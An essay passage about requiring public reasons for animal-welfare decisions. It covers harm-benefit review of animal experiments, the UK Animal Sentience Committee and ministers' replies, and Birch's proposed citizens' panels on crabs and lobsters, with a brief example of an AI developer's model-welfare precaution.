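Scientists who experiment on animals already have to give reasons of this kind. A 2010 EU directive requires an evaluation of projects on live vertebrates or cephalopods. Among other things, evaluators must check that no less harmful method is available and weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires a similar harm-benefit analysis before the Home Office licenses a project.

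In 2013, the European Commission set up an expert group. *Reviewing the Review*, a pilot study of the Swedish system, reports that the group told reviewers not to assume that a scientist's claims of benefit are correct, and to be ready to challenge outdated views, such as the belief that animals do not need pain relief.

The instructions are hard to follow. Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, find that the system treats knowledge alone as a low benefit and a new treatment or vaccine as a high one, although nobody can tell beforehand whether a project will lead to either. *Harm-Benefit Analysis May Not Be the Best Approach to Ensure Minimal Harms* adds the familiar objection that harms and benefits can rarely be measured on the same scale. Hajosi and Grimm (2025), in *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, describe the available guidance for reviewers as sparse and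 often incomplete, and assemble a fuller method from the useful parts.

These are good reasons to distrust a reviewer's verdict on whether the benefit is worth the harm, but weaker reasons to abandon the review. A committee can still find out whether the experiment is well designed and whether the animals will get pain relief.

Reviewers do not have to decide whether an animal can feel, because the directive lists the animals it covers. Scientists must give reviewers reasons for operating on an octopus but not for operating on a crayfish, so the duty to give reasons does not extend to the animals whose ability to feel is most in doubt.

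### The Animal Sentience Committee

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crayfish. It also created the Animal Sentience Committee, a group of experts who choose which decisions by UK ministers to examine. They assess whether the government has had "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animals' welfare. They may recommend changes but cannot order them, and they do not address the definition of sentience.

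Ministers must answer each report in Parliament within three months, not counting long recesses. According to the Act's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the deadline is meant to make ministers engage with the recommendations in appropriate detail.

Ministers sometimes give reasons for rejecting advice. In February 2025 the UK's Animal Sentience Committee made 16 recommendations on how the authorities enforce animal-welfare law, the first of which was to create a central body to direct the work. *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025) rejected that body as costly and slow to set up, and argued that scarce money was better spent on enforcement itself. It promised that the government would begin auditing local authorities' work on farms that year and help them collect data in a standard form. The committee's influence on these plans is hard to judge, since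 ministers were already working on the data. But an opponent could check and contest the claim about costs, which is what Mureinik wanted.

Other responses have less substance. In March 2026 the committee reported on new limits on lead ammunition, less than three weeks before they came into force. It worried that shooters might kill less cleanly if they changed their ammunition but not their habits, and that a three-year transition might be too short for people who put down livestock by shooting. In the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026), ministers "note" the committee's remarks nine times. They explained the three-year period, which officials had already doubled from 18 months after consulting people who do this work, but their only new commitment was to monitor the guidance that shooting organisations produce.

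A third report, about a 2022 law on glue traps, appeared almost four years after Parliament passed the law. Ministers thanked the committee for its "validation" that they had properly considered animal welfare at the time.

The Animal Sentience Committee made its most useful remark for lobsters in a letter about the government's animal-welfare strategy. It suggested that the Animal Welfare Act, the main English law against cruelty, could be updated to protect decapods and cephalopods. Ministers' duty to reply applies only to formal reports, so they may ignore the suggestion. If the committee wants an answer about boiling lobsters, it should ask in a formal report.

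### Parliaments that check their own laws

A legislature can also examine proportionality before it passes a law. Appleby and Carter (2021), in *Parliaments, Proportionality and Facts*, argue that Australian parliaments have a duty to do so. They give the example of New South Wales, which cut the amount that unions and other outside campaigners could spend on elections to $500,000, about half the earlier limit. A parliamentary committee had recommended first finding out whether campaigners could reasonably make their case for that sum. Nobody did, and the High Court struck down the limit. The parliaments of Victoria and Tasmania examined the facts when they debated laws to keep protesters away from abortion clinics, and the court upheld those laws.

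Someone could easily have made the missing inquiry by asking campaigners what a campaign costs. A legislature considering Rule A could just as easily ask small restaurants what they would pay for a stunner and how many lobsters they boil. It could also publish the expert evidence about the animals and explain how it assessed that evidence.

### Birch's citizens' panel

All these bodies consist of experts or politicians. Birch does not want experts' values to settle what is proportionate. He thinks elections are a poor way to settle it too, because they turn on taxes and spending, and voters hardly look at what a candidate thinks about crabs. He would give the question of proportionality to a panel of ordinary citizens. For crabs and lobsters it would work like this:

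1. Officials and their scientific advisers draw up a short list of feasible options and publish it well before the panel meets. People with a stake in the matter can force further feasible options onto the list. Fishmongers might add chilling on ice, and an animal charity might add Rule B, the ban on sales.
2. The organisers choose about 150 people at random, in proportions that match the population.
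3. The panel decides whether to bring in extra members to speak for those whom the decision affects, and hears from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and interested groups.
4. It takes the four PARC tests in turn, with about a day for each. Experts answer factual questions, such as how far each option would reduce the risk. The citizens answer the questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. They talk in groups of 10 to 25, then come back together and vote.
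5. The panel votes on its final recommendations, and a secretariat writes them up.
6. Elected politicians adopt, amend or reject the result.

A separate panel of experts decides beforehand whether crabs are sentience candidates, so the citizens do not vote on that question. The number of citizens, 150, is a compromise between the samples of at least 1,000 that pollsters prefer and a group small enough to hold a discussion.

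Birch proposes a referendum as a last resort if the panel's advice contradicts one of the government's central election promises. Such a conflict is unlikely over the treatment of lobsters. His example is a panel that recommends a moratorium on AI to a government elected to invest in it.

### Laboratories, companies and kitchens

Birch wants smaller organisations to act without waiting decades for the state. A university or research funder could run its own panel on a topic such as neural organoid research. If it can't afford a panel, a small committee with some lay members could use the proportionality tests. British research institutions already have ethical review boards with lay members, some of whom have told Birch that the experts make them feel marginal. The tests would give these members a definite task, since anyone can answer the questions about values.

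The head of a laboratory, the boss of a technology start-up or a chef may have to decide alone. Birch suggests that they ask themselves whether they could justify the decision to a panel. He calls this a poor substitute for a real discussion, acceptable when someone lacks the time or money for one but not when they merely find it inconvenient.

In August 2025 the AI developer Anthropic gave public reasons for a precaution of this sort when it announced that two of its language models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could end a conversation in its consumer chat service if a user persisted in abuse. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but was looking for "low-cost" ways to reduce the risk to their welfare in case they did. In tests, one of the models had avoided harmful tasks and shown what the company called apparent distress when users pressed for harmful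 content. The models were to end a chat only as a last resort, and not when the user might be in danger. The user could start a new chat at once.

This is respectable public reasoning. Anthropic named its aim, admitted the doubt, described its evidence and limited the burden on users. The evidence is weak, since the model may only be imitating human distress, but it is enough for so light a measure. The announcement is less convincing on whether the measure works. Anthropic gave no independent evidence that ending a chat spares the model anything, and did not say what findings would lead it to drop the feature or go further. It also judged for itself which precautions were cheap enough to take, although it sells the product. By Birch's standard, a company of its size has no excuse for relying on an imagined panel instead of convening a real one.

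### Objections

People who must give reasons soon learn to produce them by rote. For *Making Legal Knowledge Work* (2022), Bomhoff sat in on the commercial crash courses that prepare German law students for their state exam. These courses teach proportionality as a template to memorise. One tutor compared using such templates to building with Lego and added, "Nothing intellectual about it". Bomhoff's deeper complaint is that the practice cases can always be solved. Students rarely face a tragic choice, and they learn to take existing arrangements as the starting point.

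The nine "notes" about lead ammunition suggest that ministers can learn the habit too. The best protection is an outsider who can choose the questions and publish a reply, as the Animal Sentience Committee can. Such an outsider does less to address Bomhoff's point about starting points, because a panel given a list of precautions will ask whether each one is justified but may never ask whether it is justified to boil lobsters.

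Experts might also steer a citizens' panel. Birch feared this before he answered questions for public panels on genome editing, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ran in 2021 and 2022. He found that the citizens accepted what the experts told them about science but disagreed with them about values. They saw, for instance, that breeding disease-resistant animals could entrench intensive farming. This is encouraging, but it is the impression of one of the experts involved.

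Whoever writes the list of options may steer the decision before the discussion starts. Birch finds that Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on cutting emissions, chose among moderate options that experts had selected. As far as he can tell, its members never saw the Green Party's plan for a carbon tax of £500 a tonne. Votes on vague options settled little. Forests and better forest management won 99% support, but the political parties' promises ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Letting outsiders add options would help, but officials could still exclude some, such as a ban on lobster sales, by calling them unfeasible.

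The last objection is that nobody can give reasons to a lobster. Möller builds on the philosopher Rainer Forst, who derives the right to a justification from people's ability to give reasons and ask for them. Kumm requires reasons that others might reasonably accept. A lobster cannot give, ask for or accept reasons, so on either account it is hard to see how anyone could owe a lobster a justification.

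Explaining things to a being who may not understand is sometimes worthwhile. While Kate Bainbridge lay unresponsive, nobody told her that she had a feeding tube, and she later wrote, "I wondered why I did not eat." An explanation would not comfort a lobster, but the people who decide what happens to it can owe their reasons to other people, an assumption behind the Animal Sentience Committee's reports. If a minister had to tell Parliament why restaurants may still boil lobsters alive, members of parliament and voters could judge the answer whether or not lobsters feel anything.
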